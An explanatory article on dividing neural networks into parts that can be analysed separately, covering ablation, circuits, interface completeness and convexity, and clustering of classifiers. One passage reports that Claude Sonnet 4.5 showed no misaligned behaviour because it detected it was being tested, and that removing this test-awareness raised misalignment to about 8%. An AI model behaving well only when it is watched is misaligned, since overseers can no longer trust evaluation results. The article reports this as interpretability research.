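# Dividing neural networks into parts that can be analysed separately

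## Neural networks as graphs, and why researchers want to take them apart

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, which a computer sets automatically from examples. Some networks classify images, and others, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every constant in it, but that isn't enough to understand why the network gives the answers it does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the explanation in the network's internal calculation. In a large model, this calculation is far too big for a person to follow as a whole, so researchers would like to divide it into parts, understand each part separately, and combine the results into an explanation of the whole. They don't yet know how far this is possible in trained networks.

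### A network with four neurons

A neuron, the basic unit of the calculation, takes several numbers, multiplies each by a constant called a weight, adds up the products and another constant called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function. ReLU, a common and simple activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function like this, stacking neurons would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Neurons that process the same inputs in parallel form a layer.

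Here is a network with two inputs, each of them 0 or 1, and four neurons in two layers:

```
x1, x2 --> a = ReLU(x1 - x2)      --(weight 1)----+
x1, x2 --> b = ReLU(x2 - x1)      --(weight 1)----+--> d = ReLU(a + b + 0.1c)
x1, x2 --> c = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)  --(weight 0.1)--+
```

The output d, rounded to the nearest whole number, is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The drawing is a computational graph, in which nodes hold values and edges show which values are used to compute others. It has six nodes, including the inputs, and nine edges, six into the first layer and three into d. A part of the network, or subgraph, is any set of nodes together with the edges between them.

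In a real network, gradient descent sets the weights, rather than a person. It starts from random weights, measures the error on a batch of examples, and works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the process many times. This procedure can easily leave behind a neuron like c, which makes the output wrong by 0.1 in one case out of four, because removing it would lower the error only slightly.

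### Taking pieces out

Ablation means removing a component's influence, for example by setting its value to zero or to its average. The table shows every neuron's value for each pair of inputs, and then the output after two different ablations.

| x1, x2 | a | b | c | d | d with b set to zero | d with c deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
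| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With b set to zero, the network fails only on the input pair (0, 1). Setting b to its average over the four rows, 0.25, gives the same result after rounding, but it also changes the outputs in the other three rows (to 0.25, 1.25 and 0.35). The size of the measured effect therefore depends partly on the replacement value.

Pruning means deleting components while trying to keep a chosen behaviour. Neuron c can be deleted because the network's rounded answers stay the same without it. A mask records which components are kept (1) and which are deleted (0), so in the order a, b, c, d the mask here is 1, 1, 0, 1. Suppose instead that the network only has to be right when x2 is 0. Then b can be deleted too, because the mask 1, 0, 0, 1 gives exactly the right output in those cases. A researcher who ran only this test would report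 that a and d are enough to detect whether the inputs differ, but those two neurons give the wrong answer in half the cases where the inputs do differ.

The graph left after pruning is an example of a circuit, a subgraph said to produce one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes two ways researchers look for circuits in language models. Some define a capability by a dataset of queries that exercise it, and count a circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Others trace how the model arrived at its answer to a single query. In both cases the circuit depends on the data the researchers chose, and the disappearance of b above shows how much that choice can matter.

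### Attention heads and the residual stream

Modern language models are transformers, and their graphs are less tidy than the four-neuron one. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token's position. That running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write layer l as two additions:

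```
h'(l) = h(l-1) + Attn_l( h(l-1) )
h(l)  = h'(l)  + MLP_l( h'(l) )
```

Attn stands for a group of attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes three smaller vectors at every position, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values. If the head gives the earlier word "cat" a share of 0.9 at the word "it", most of what the head adds at "it" comes from "cat". MLP stands for a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each position separately. It is a layer of ordinary neurons like a, b and c, followed by another set of weights.

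Applied layer by layer, the two equations make the final vector equal to the original token vector plus everything that the attention groups and MLPs have added. Barez and colleagues consider this helpful for analysis because the total separates into one term per component, but it also makes the graph harder to cut. Suppose a transformer has twelve layers, and we draw one node for each attention group and each MLP, plus one for the input and one for the output. The graph then has 26 nodes. Since whatever one component adds is available to all later ones, every pair of nodes is connected, which gives 325 edges. The drawing alone doesn't show where to cut. Many of those edges may carry almost nothing, but we can only find out which ones by measuring them.

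Superposition is a further complication. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, where a feature is whatever in the network's activity corresponds to some concept. For example, two neurons can store three features, A, B and C, as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are evenly spaced around a circle. Each feature is read by multiplying the two neurons' values by the corresponding components of its direction, adding the products and applying ReLU. When A alone is active at strength 1, the readings are 1 for A and 0 for B and C. When A and B are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.5, so the scheme works well only if features seldom occur together. Ablating the first neuron by setting it to zero removes A entirely and reduces B and C to three quarters of their strength, so dividing a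 network by neurons may not separate its features.

Superposition would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis, since such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability startup Goodfire goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blaming ordinary and mostly fixable faults in the early models that researchers studied. This explanation affects whether neurons are the right units to sort into parts.

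### Why a network has no ready-made parts

Programmers manage large programs by writing them in pieces, since no one could follow all the instructions of an operating system at once. A function that sorts a list, for example, has declared inputs and a declared output, so someone can test it alone or prove it correct, and then rely on it without rereading it. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues compared mechanistic interpretability to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read (quoted in testingthewaters 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

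Unlike a compiled program, a trained network never had source code divided into functions. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to lower one error, and does not require them to form separate parts. Engineers do divide the network into layers and heads, but a layer is a stage in the calculation and need not have a single job. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that even with strong evidence that a concept sits in one part of a model, researchers can sometimes change the model's knowledge of it by altering another part. Models also sometimes follow different procedures for variations of the same task. An investigator who finds one pathway for a behaviour therefore cannot assume that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues include among the field's limits that an explanation may capture a real cause but miss others.

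According to testingthewaters, Goodfire's researchers removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a language model, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. So most of the activity matters little to the prediction. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the network has separable parts, because the neurons that do matter could be different for every sentence and could all feed one another.

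### Explaining a piece fully or the whole roughly

Erik Jenner, in *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, describes two ways to make a network's computation small enough to understand. A researcher can explain part of it completely, or describe all of it coarsely. The names come from mathematics. A subset keeps only some elements of a set, while a quotient keeps them all but treats certain elements as the same. Jenner compares a subset to a chapter of a book and a quotient to a summary. Someone who reads only the chapter knows its exact words but not the rest of the book, while someone who reads only the summary knows the outline of the whole plot but not the wording.

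The four-neuron network shows both. With everything else deleted, a and d still produce the exact output, but only when x2 is 0. A coarse description covers all four inputs. In it, a and b form a module (a part with its own function) that measures how far the inputs differ, and d passes the measurement on. This description ignores c and treats outputs of 0 and 0.1 as the same, but it is still a claim about the mechanism. Jenner excludes descriptions that only fit a simpler function to the outputs, such as "d is about 1 when the inputs differ" on its own.

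In Jenner's classification, the subset side includes the study of how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, identifies the indirect object of a sentence. The quotient side includes the familiar account of image classifiers, in which early layers detect curves and later layers combine them into larger shapes, and research that sorts neurons into clusters. Work on a small network that does modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) falls under both, because the part that researchers explained was nearly the whole network.

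Jenner calls the argument hand-wavy, and a commenter objected that it can be reversed, because a broad model of a network holds only for some range of inputs and so is the one that resembles a subset. The objection seems right about inputs, but it does not affect the distinction that matters for dividing a model, between knowing the inside of one piece and knowing how all the pieces fit together.

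Dividing a model needs both kinds of knowledge. Researchers who draw boundaries make a coarse claim about what the model's parts are and what passes between them, but they need detailed circuit work to explain what happens inside each part and to check the claim. Circuit work without boundaries gives accurate accounts of fragments but doesn't show what lies outside them. Jenner argues that good boundaries would also let many researchers work in parallel, which is very hard without them. The two steps help each other, since neurons are much easier to interpret for someone who already suspects that they belong to, say, a learned tree search, and a close look at a few neurons can show that the suspicion was wrong. At the time of writing, Jenner thought that most interpretability research was nearer the subset side and knew of only two clear examples of high-level quotient work. Researchers can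 do the detailed work on each part separately only if they find parts whose interfaces, the points where values enter and leave, are simple enough.

### How much weight laboratories give the aim

Two of the largest laboratories now give this work less priority than they did. *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, described mechanistic interpretability as one of the company's longest-term bets on safety. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its main historical aim of fully understanding models by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that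 reasoning reveals less. Another is a series of incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets, whose causes need investigating. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour.

Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced a similar turn on 1 December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They thought near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach, while cruder tools were already producing results. Their leading example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour because it detected that it was being tested. Researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between prompts describing a test and prompts describing a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.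 Nanda (2025) pointed out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this required no detailed understanding of the model.

The DeepMind team did not call the ambitious work useless or ask others to stop. Its disappointment is some evidence that full decomposition is hard, but much of that disappointment came from a year spent on sparse autoencoders, which extract features rather than parts with known inputs and outputs. There is also still commercial interest. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

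## How entry and exit nodes let a part be studied alone

To study one part of a network separately, a researcher has to know which values come into it from other nodes and which of its values other nodes use. A node in the part is an entry node if it has an incoming edge from outside the part or is one of the network's inputs. It is an exit node if it has an edge going out of the part or holds one of the network's outputs. The entry and exit nodes make up the part's interface.

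In the four-neuron network above, a and b can form a part. Both are entry nodes, because they use x1 and x2, and both are exit nodes, because they feed d. Four edges enter the part, but they carry only two values. *Automatic Application-Specific Instruction-Set Extensions under Microarchitectural Constraints* (Atasu, Pozzi and Ienne, 2003) defines how to count the values entering and leaving a part, in order to find groups of operations that a processor could run as one instruction. For a part S, IN(S) is the number of outside nodes that feed S, so an outside value counts once even if five nodes in S use it. OUT(S) is the number of nodes in S that feed the outside. For a and b, IN and OUT are both 2.

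A part can be studied separately only if its interface is complete, meaning that it accounts for every edge crossing the boundary. The exit values then depend only on the values coming in, and anyone can compute them by working through the part's nodes in order, without running the rest of the network.

The part S also has to be convex, a term used by compiler writers. Atasu and colleagues call S convex if no path between two of its nodes goes through a node outside S. Otherwise, some of the part's inputs depend on its own outputs.

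Lastly, the interface has to be narrow, meaning that few enough values cross it for a person to describe them. Completeness and convexity are yes-or-no properties of the graph, but narrowness has no natural threshold. Atasu and colleagues could take their limits from the hardware, since a processor has a fixed number of ports for reading and writing values. The number of values can also understate how much information crosses, because a value in a real network is often a 16-bit number with 65,536 possible settings, and even a small number can encode several facts. For example, if x1 and x2 are bits, the value x1 + 2·x2 reveals both.

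### An example with three parts

XOR (exclusive or) is 1 when its two inputs differ, and AND is 1 when both its inputs are 1. This network computes (x1 XOR x2) AND (x3 XOR x4):

```
left part:     a1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)    a2 = ReLU(x2 - x1)    p = ReLU(a1 + a2)
right part:    b1 = ReLU(x3 - x4)    b2 = ReLU(x4 - x3)    q = ReLU(b1 + b2)
joining part:  y  = ReLU(p + q - 1)
```

Two values enter the left part and one leaves it, so a table of four cases describes it fully. The right part needs another four cases, and so does the joining part, where y is 1 only if p and q are both 1. The three parts have 12 cases in total, compared with 16 for the whole network, so dividing it is hardly worthwhile.

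The reduction in cases grows quickly with network size. A network with 20 binary inputs has 2^20 = 1,048,576 cases. If it consists of two halves with 10 inputs each, and each half sends a single bit to a joining part, the three tables have only 2 × 1,024 + 4 = 2,052 cases, about 511 times fewer. Together they still give the exact output for every input. Dividing the network further helps up to a point. Four groups of five inputs need 4 × 32 + 16 = 144 cases, but ten groups of two need 10 × 4 + 1,024 = 1,064, because the joining part then has ten inputs.

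All this relies on narrow exits. Here is the count for the two halves when each one sends more bits:

| Bits leaving each half | Cases for the joining part | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,052 |
| 3 | 64 | 2,112 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 67,584 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,050,624 |

With ten bits, each half could copy its inputs to its exits and leave all the computation to the joining part. The division would still be complete and convex, but useless.

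### A stray edge

Suppose training has left an extra edge from x1 to q with weight −1, so that q = ReLU(b1 + b2 − x1). A researcher who overlooks it and tests the right part only on x3 and x4, with no input from x1, will find that it computes XOR perfectly. Combining the three tables then gives y = 1 for four of the 16 inputs, but the real network gives 1 for only two of them, the ones where x1 is 0.

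Counting the edge fixes the error, but dividing the network no longer reduces the number of cases. Three values now enter the right part, which needs eight cases, so the total rises to 4 + 8 + 4 = 16, the same as for the undivided network. Dividing the 20-input network still helps when there is one stray input, which doubles the cases for one half and brings the total to 1,024 + 2,048 + 4 = 3,076. Each further stray input doubles that half's cases again, and if all ten inputs of one half also reach the other, the total is larger than for the undivided network.

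If the stray weight were −0.01, q would fall only from 1 to 0.99, and rounding would hide the difference. Ordinary trained networks have many small weights, so a strictly complete interface may include nearly everything. In practice, researchers have to leave some edges out, which introduces errors. How those errors grow as they pass between parts is a separate problem.

Engineers meet the same obstacle when they save memory during training by storing only some values and recomputing the others. *Optimal Gradient Checkpoint Search for Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2018) looks for stretches of the graph that connect to the rest only at their two ends. In one example, the nodes v2 and v4 cannot be the ends of such a stretch because v3, which lies between them, also depends on v1.

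### A path that leaves and comes back

If we replace the stray edge from x1 with an edge from p to q of weight −1, then q = ReLU(b1 + b2 − p). The part consisting of a1, a2, p and y isn't convex, because the path from p to q to y leaves it and comes back. The values entering the part are x1, x2 and q.

A researcher can still write out all eight cases and will find that y is 1 whenever x1 and x2 differ and q is 1. This describes the part correctly, but in the network y is always 0, because the new edge forces q to 0 when p is 1, and y is 0 anyway when p is 0. Some of the eight cases can't occur because q depends on what the part has already computed, so it can't vary freely like x1 and x2. To find out which cases can occur, the researcher has to study q's neuron along with the part.

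One way to repair this is to make y a part by itself. The other is to absorb q, which changes the incoming values to x1, x2, b1 and b2. In a large network, the path may run through thousands of nodes before it returns, and absorbing them all could leave a part too big to study.

A nonconvex group causes a more abrupt failure in a compiler. *Optimal Kernel Orchestration for Tensor Programs with Korch* (Hu, Marimuthu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that groups a neural network's operations into kernels, which are programs that a graphics processor runs in one go. In a nonconvex group, one operation needs a result from an operation outside the group, which in turn needs a result from another member of the group. The group's kernel and the outside operation's kernel would each have to wait for the other to finish, so neither could start.

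Even if every part is convex, two parts can still depend on each other. Suppose that neuron r feeds s, and t feeds u, and someone groups r with u and s with t. No path leaves either group and returns to it, yet each group needs a value from the other. Özkaya and Çatalyürek (2022), in *A Simple and Elegant Mathematical Formulation for the Acyclic DAG Partitioning Problem*, rule this out by requiring that the quotient graph, which has one node for each part and keeps the edges between parts, contain no cycles. *Practical Performance Guarantees for Pipelined DNN Inference* (2023) imposes the same rule when it splits a network across processors. The rule lets someone studying the network treat each part as a single step. It is probably stricter than necessary if they only want to understand the network, because they could still work out all four neurons in order from a description that lists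 which exit depends on which entry.

### Regions with one way in and one way out

Program analysis has a stricter version of the same idea. In 1994, Johnson, Pearson and Pingali, in *The Program Structure Tree*, defined single-entry single-exit regions for control flow graphs, in which nodes are blocks of a program and edges show which block may run next. Two edges, a and b, enclose such a region if:

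- every path from the program's start to b goes through a
- every path from a to the program's end goes through b
- every loop that contains one of the two edges also contains the other

The condition on loops prevents a program from jumping back into the middle of a region or out of it. The graphs of the networks discussed here have no loops, so they satisfy this condition.

Any two of the smallest regions of this kind are either separate or nested, so the regions form a tree. Johnson and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds them in time proportional to the number of edges. In standard benchmark programs, roughly 97% of the regions had a nesting depth of six or less. Each region is itself a control flow graph, so an analysis method that works on a whole program also works on one region, and the tree shows how to combine the results.

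The analogy with neural networks is imperfect because a single entry edge is a much stronger condition in a computational graph, where edges carry the data itself. In a control flow graph, it means that execution arrives at one place, but the code inside can still read any variable in memory. Even the left XOR part above fails the stronger condition, because it needs two inputs. We could draw the two inputs as one edge carrying a pair of numbers, but then one edge could also carry a million numbers, and requiring a single entry edge would no longer limit how much data enters the part.

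In work on attributing a neural network's predictions to events in its input, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) use "module" to mean a stretch of the network that connects to the rest only through its input and output layers. A module need not have a distinct function. When two parallel modules use the same inputs, Xiong and colleagues insert a layer that copies the shared neurons, so that the modules no longer overlap. The copies always hold equal values, and anyone combining the descriptions of the two modules has to keep them equal, just as the left and right XOR parts must receive the same x1 if both use it.

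### Cutting without explaining

Software for running trained models can cut them at points the user chooses. OpenVINO's *[LEGACY] Cutting Off Parts of a Model*, from Intel's documentation for an older version of its conversion tool, explains how to name new entry and exit nodes and keep only the part between them. Users might do this because the tool can't translate some operations, because a part is needed only for training, or because they want to isolate a fault. In the worked example, which uses the image classifier Inception V1, a user can cut out a single ReLU operation near the beginning. The tool then creates a new input for it of 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 numbers, compared with 150,528 for the image that the whole network takes. The tool also separates constants from variables, as any count of an interface should. A convolution (an operation that slides a small filter over the image)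 takes in data and weights, but only the data needs a new input, because the weights are fixed.

Intel has since dropped the feature. OpenVINO's *Transition from Legacy Conversion API* recommends cutting the model in the software that produced it. For models in the ONNX file format, this takes one function call, and ONNX defines the extracted piece only by the names of its input and output tensors (arrays of numbers).

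An algorithm can choose the boundaries. To find good places to convert numbers to a more compact format, *Linear-Time Non-Local Codec Placement for Machine Learning Model Compression* (Spallanzani, 2026) divides a model's graph into connected pieces, each with a bottleneck node that lies on every route through the piece. Compared with converting numbers separately at every operation, the method reduced the estimated data traffic in four models by 24% to 44%. The boundaries depend on which operations can share a number format, so there is no reason to expect them to match anything the model has learned. Likewise, someone can cut out the ReLU in Inception V1 and run it correctly without learning anything new about what its 64 channels detect.

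### Where a transformer can be cut

The twelve-layer transformer from the previous section had 26 nodes, with every pair connected. If a part of this graph contains two nodes but omits one that the model computes between them, a path runs from the earlier node through the omitted one to the later one, so the part isn't convex. The only convex parts are therefore unbroken runs of nodes in the order the model computes them, and there are 351 of these out of about 67 million possible parts. For example, a convex part that contains an attention group in layer 2 and an MLP in layer 9 must also contain every node between them. Drawing each attention head as a separate node relaxes this restriction slightly, because heads in the same layer don't feed one another, and so does ignoring edges that carry almost nothing.

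A transformer can always be cut between two layers. The residual stream at that point contains everything the later layers use, and nothing flows back from them to the earlier layers, so the interface is complete and both halves are convex. But the whole stream crosses the cut at every token. In GPT-2 small the stream has 768 numbers per token, so a 20-token prompt produces 15,360 numbers at the cut, whereas a person can read the original 20 tokens. Dividing a transformer by layers therefore tends to produce two parts that are each hard to analyse, with an interface between them that nobody can describe.

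Smaller pieces have a different problem, which is that explaining one can require an account of most of the model. A single neuron in an MLP is convex by definition and about as narrow as a part can be, since it takes one weighted sum of the stream and produces one number. But every earlier component may have contributed to that sum, and every later component may use the result. The same is true of a single attention head, which also takes in information from other tokens. So a narrow part needs to have few values going in and out, and a researcher also has to be able to say what those values stand for without describing everything that produced them.

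Some recent designs widen the cut between layers further by using hyper-connections, which replace the residual stream with several parallel streams. The model mixes these streams at each layer, so a cut between layers has to include all of them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly. The *Motif 3* technical report (2026) describes a model in which the mixing proportions depend on the token, so the streams don't stay separate enough to be treated as ready-made parts.

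*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) describes attention residuals, which give every layer separate access to each earlier output. Each layer combines these outputs in its own learned proportions, so no single sum can serve all the later layers. If a twelve-layer transformer of this kind is cut halfway, 13 vectors cross the cut for each token, one from the input and two from each of the first six layers. Each vector comes from a known component, whereas an ordinary residual stream adds them all together. This may make the interface easier to describe even though it is wider, but the design is meant to improve training, not interpretability.

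Another option is to build narrow interfaces into the network from the start, since ordinary training gives no reason to expect them. *Neural net / decision tree hybrids*, written when GPT-3 was the standard example of a large language model, suggests a graph of small networks that exchange only limited information. Its author guessed that people might soon understand networks of 500,000 parameters (the adjustable constants). A model with 3 × 10^14 parameters would still make 600 million pieces of that size, so the plan also relies on shrinking the model about a thousandfold. To check their understanding of a piece, researchers would write a replacement by hand, put it into the network, and see whether performance recovered after some more training. The author was willing to accept slightly worse performance for a network that could be understood this way, but had so far tried the code only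 on simple tables of data.

### Parts and circuits

A circuit is also a subgraph, but it differs from a part with a complete interface in how the researcher treats the edges that cross the boundary. A part's output is f(v, u), where v is the incoming values of interest and u is all other incoming values. A complete description covers how f changes with both v and u. For a circuit, the researcher fixes u at a constant, such as zero or an average, and describes only how f changes with v.

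The network with the stray edge from x1 to q shows how much this can matter. If a researcher deletes the edge, b1, b2 and q form a circuit that computes x3 XOR x4 correctly in all four cases. A complete interface includes x1 as well, which gives the same three neurons eight cases, and q is always 0 in the four where x1 is 1. The circuit therefore describes only the four cases where x1 is 0. If the researcher instead fixes x1 at its average of 0.5, q is 0.5 whenever x3 and x4 differ, although its actual value in those cases is 1 when x1 is 0 and 0 when x1 is 1.

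Circuits are still useful evidence, because they can show that a few components are enough for a behaviour when everything else is held constant. But they can't simply be joined into an account of the whole model, which has to cover what happens when connected circuits change together. If one circuit feeds another, and the researcher found each while holding the other constant, neither description covers this.

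### Which entry values to study

Even when a part's interface is complete, the researcher still has to choose which incoming values to try. In the four-neuron network, d adds a and b, plus a small contribution from c. On the network's four possible inputs, a and b are never both 1, so the descriptions "d adds a and b" and "d is 1 if either a or b is 1" agree on all four. They differ only when a and b are both 1, where the sum is 2.

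Studying a part only on the values that occur is partly a practical choice, since two 16-bit numbers already have more than four billion combinations. Training also shaped the part only on the values that came up, so its response to any others may be accidental. Including accidental responses makes a description longer without explaining more about how the model works.

But in practice "the values that occur" usually means the values in some dataset, and a narrow dataset can make a necessary neuron look useless, as in the earlier pruning example. Rare inputs may matter most to someone checking a model for dangerous behaviour. Further training can also change the values that other parts send to this one. A description that covers all entry values would still hold after such a change, as long as the part itself stayed the same.

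It is probably better to describe the part over a stated range of input values, wider than the dataset covers but narrower than all possible values, and then check that the other parts stay within that range. For d, the simpler description holds if a and b are always 0 or 1 and never both 1. Whoever studies a and b can confirm this from the formulas for a and b, because with binary inputs x1 − x2 is −1, 0 or 1, and x2 − x1 always has the opposite sign. The two researchers need to agree only on that condition. Such a short proof is seldom available for parts of a large model, so researchers have to estimate the range from recorded values, and their description may fail on an input that produces a value outside it.

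## Finding parts from the pattern of connections

The parts of the small networks above were easy to see because their formulas came in separate groups. In a trained network, researchers first have to find candidate parts, and the obvious place to look is the connections between neurons. If the neurons in a group are strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the rest of the network, the group may work largely by itself. Network scientists call such groups clusters or communities and have standard methods for finding them.

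To apply these methods, researchers treat each neuron as a node and use the absolute value of each connection's weight as the strength of an edge, so weights of 2 and −2 count the same. They don't use the biases or the data. Most researchers also ignore the direction of the edges for simplicity, according to *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). But convexity depends on direction, so a clustering algorithm that ignores direction can group neurons in layers 1 and 3 while leaving out a layer-2 neuron that connects them.

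### Scoring a division

The normalised cut measures how much connection strength leaves each group, relative to the group's size:

```
n-cut = sum over groups X of  W(X) / vol(X)
```

W(X) is the total strength of the edges leaving X. The volume, vol(X), is the total strength of the edges at each node, summed over the nodes in X, so an edge with both ends in X counts twice. Lower scores are better. Without dividing by volume, the best score would often go to a split that only cuts off one weakly connected neuron.

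Here are two triangles joined by one edge, where every edge has strength 1:

```
1       5
| \   / |
|  3-4  |
| /   \ |
2       6
```

Each triangle has three edges inside it and one leaving, so its volume is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. The normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.286. Moving neuron 3 to the other group raises it to 2/4 + 2/10 = 0.7. Dividing the normalised cut by the number of groups gives a more intuitive figure, roughly the share of a group's connection strength that leaves it (Filan, 2024, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*). For the triangles, that share is one seventh.

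The other common score is the modularity Q of the physicist Mark Newman, which researchers also use to measure evolved networks. It compares the strength inside the groups with what chance would produce:

```
Q = (1/2m) × sum over i, j in the same group of ( A_ij − k_i × k_j / 2m )
  = sum over groups X of ( inside(X)/m − (vol(X)/2m)² )
```

A_ij is the strength of the edge between nodes i and j, k_i is the total strength of the edges at node i, and m is the total strength of all edges in the graph. The term k_i × k_j / 2m is the expected strength between i and j if the edges were placed at random but each node kept its total strength. In the second line, inside(X) is the total strength of the edges within X. A higher Q means a better division. Each triangle contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² ≈ 0.179, so Q ≈ 0.357. Moving neuron 3 to the other group lowers Q to 0.122, and putting all six neurons in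 one group gives 0.

### Searching for the best division

Six neurons can form two groups in only 31 ways, but the number roughly doubles with each extra neuron, so researchers rely on approximate methods. Spectral clustering looks for a division into k groups with a low normalised cut:

1. Build the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that takes a list of node values and subtracts from each one the weighted average of its neighbours' values.
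2. Find the k eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of values that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, its eigenvalue. When the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected nodes have similar values.
3. Use each node's values in the k eigenvectors as its coordinates.
4. Group nearby points with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the average of its points.

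For the two triangles, the first eigenvector has the same value for every neuron, so it doesn't help separate them. The second, with an eigenvalue of 0.205, gives neurons 1 to 6 the values 1, 1, 0.59, −0.59, −1 and −1. Grouping the neurons by these values separates the triangles.

The Louvain algorithm tries to raise Q directly, and it doesn't need to know the number of groups:

1. Put every node in its own group.
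2. Take the nodes in turn and move each into the neighbouring group that raises Q most, if any move does. Repeat until no move helps.
3. Turn each group into a single node, add up the edges between groups, and return to step 2. Stop when Q no longer rises.

On the triangles, Q starts at −0.173. Neuron 1 joins 2. Neuron 3 then joins them, because this raises Q by 0.163, while joining 4 would raise it by only 0.051. Neuron 4 joins 5, but 5 then leaves to join 6, because 6 has fewer edges than 4 and a connection to it is therefore less likely by chance. On the next round, 4 joins 5 and 6. Merging the triangles would lower Q from 0.357 to 0, so the algorithm stops.

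### Clusters in image classifiers

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan, Casper and colleagues asked whether ordinary training produces clusters. They began with small networks, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, that classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST). Towards the end of training they pruned 90% of the weights, because pressure to save connections may be one reason brains are modular.

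A low normalised cut isn't enough to show that training created clusters, because the algorithm can find some division in any uneven set of weights. Filan and colleagues therefore also clustered copies of the networks with the weights randomly shuffled within each layer. The table gives results from Filan's thesis for ten digit classifiers trained with dropout, a method that switches off random neurons during training. Each share is the normalised cut divided by the number of groups.

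| Groups | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 17% | 16% | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 1.840 | 2.039 | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 4.222 | 4.712 | 60% | 67% | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 6.688 | 7.421 | 67% | 74% | 10 of 10 |

The clusters are real but weak. With ten groups, two thirds of a typical group's connection strength is in connections to other groups. Dividing the network into two groups gives a much cleaner separation, but shuffled networks separate slightly better, so we can't infer anything from this about what training has done.

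Results for convolutional networks were mixed. Six large classifiers trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, were all more clusterable than their shuffled copies. A medium-sized VGG network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 usually wasn't, unless training included both dropout and pruning.

Clusters may appear because different groups of neurons compute different things. To test this, Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, a task that lets a network process each digit separately. Relative to their shuffled versions, these networks were more clustered than networks whose two digits always matched, but their normalised cut was no lower. Training on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines didn't produce especially strong clusters either.

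The result that fits this idea least well comes from networks trained on random images with random labels. Networks that couldn't learn the labels were no more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. When the dataset was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled versions, with a lower average normalised cut (8.75 against 9.15). Learning random labels involves no meaningful subtasks to divide among modules, so clusters alone aren't good evidence of such subtasks.

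### Testing what the clusters do

Filan's thesis then tests the clusters' function using two measurable proxies, importance and coherence. A group of neurons is important if disconnecting it lowers accuracy a lot, and coherent if its neurons respond to related inputs. Filan split each cluster by layer and compared every piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

Several tests measured coherence. One checked whether disconnecting a piece reduced accuracy on some classes much more than on others. Another constructed an image to excite the whole piece as strongly as possible, and recorded how strongly the piece responded. If one image can excite all the neurons in a piece, they probably detect related things.

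Filan combined the results by ranking each piece against its random groups and averaging −log p, where p is the rank as a fraction and a low p means the piece is more important or more coherent. This average, the Fisher statistic, would be about 0.98 if the pieces were no different from random groups. The "typical piece" column averages 2x/(x + μ), where x is the accuracy lost by disconnecting a piece and μ is the mean accuracy lost by disconnecting one of its random groups, so 1 means no difference.

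| Network | Importance (Fisher) | Importance (typical piece) | Class differences (Fisher) | Response to one image (Fisher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.123 | 0.91 | 1.32 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.837 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
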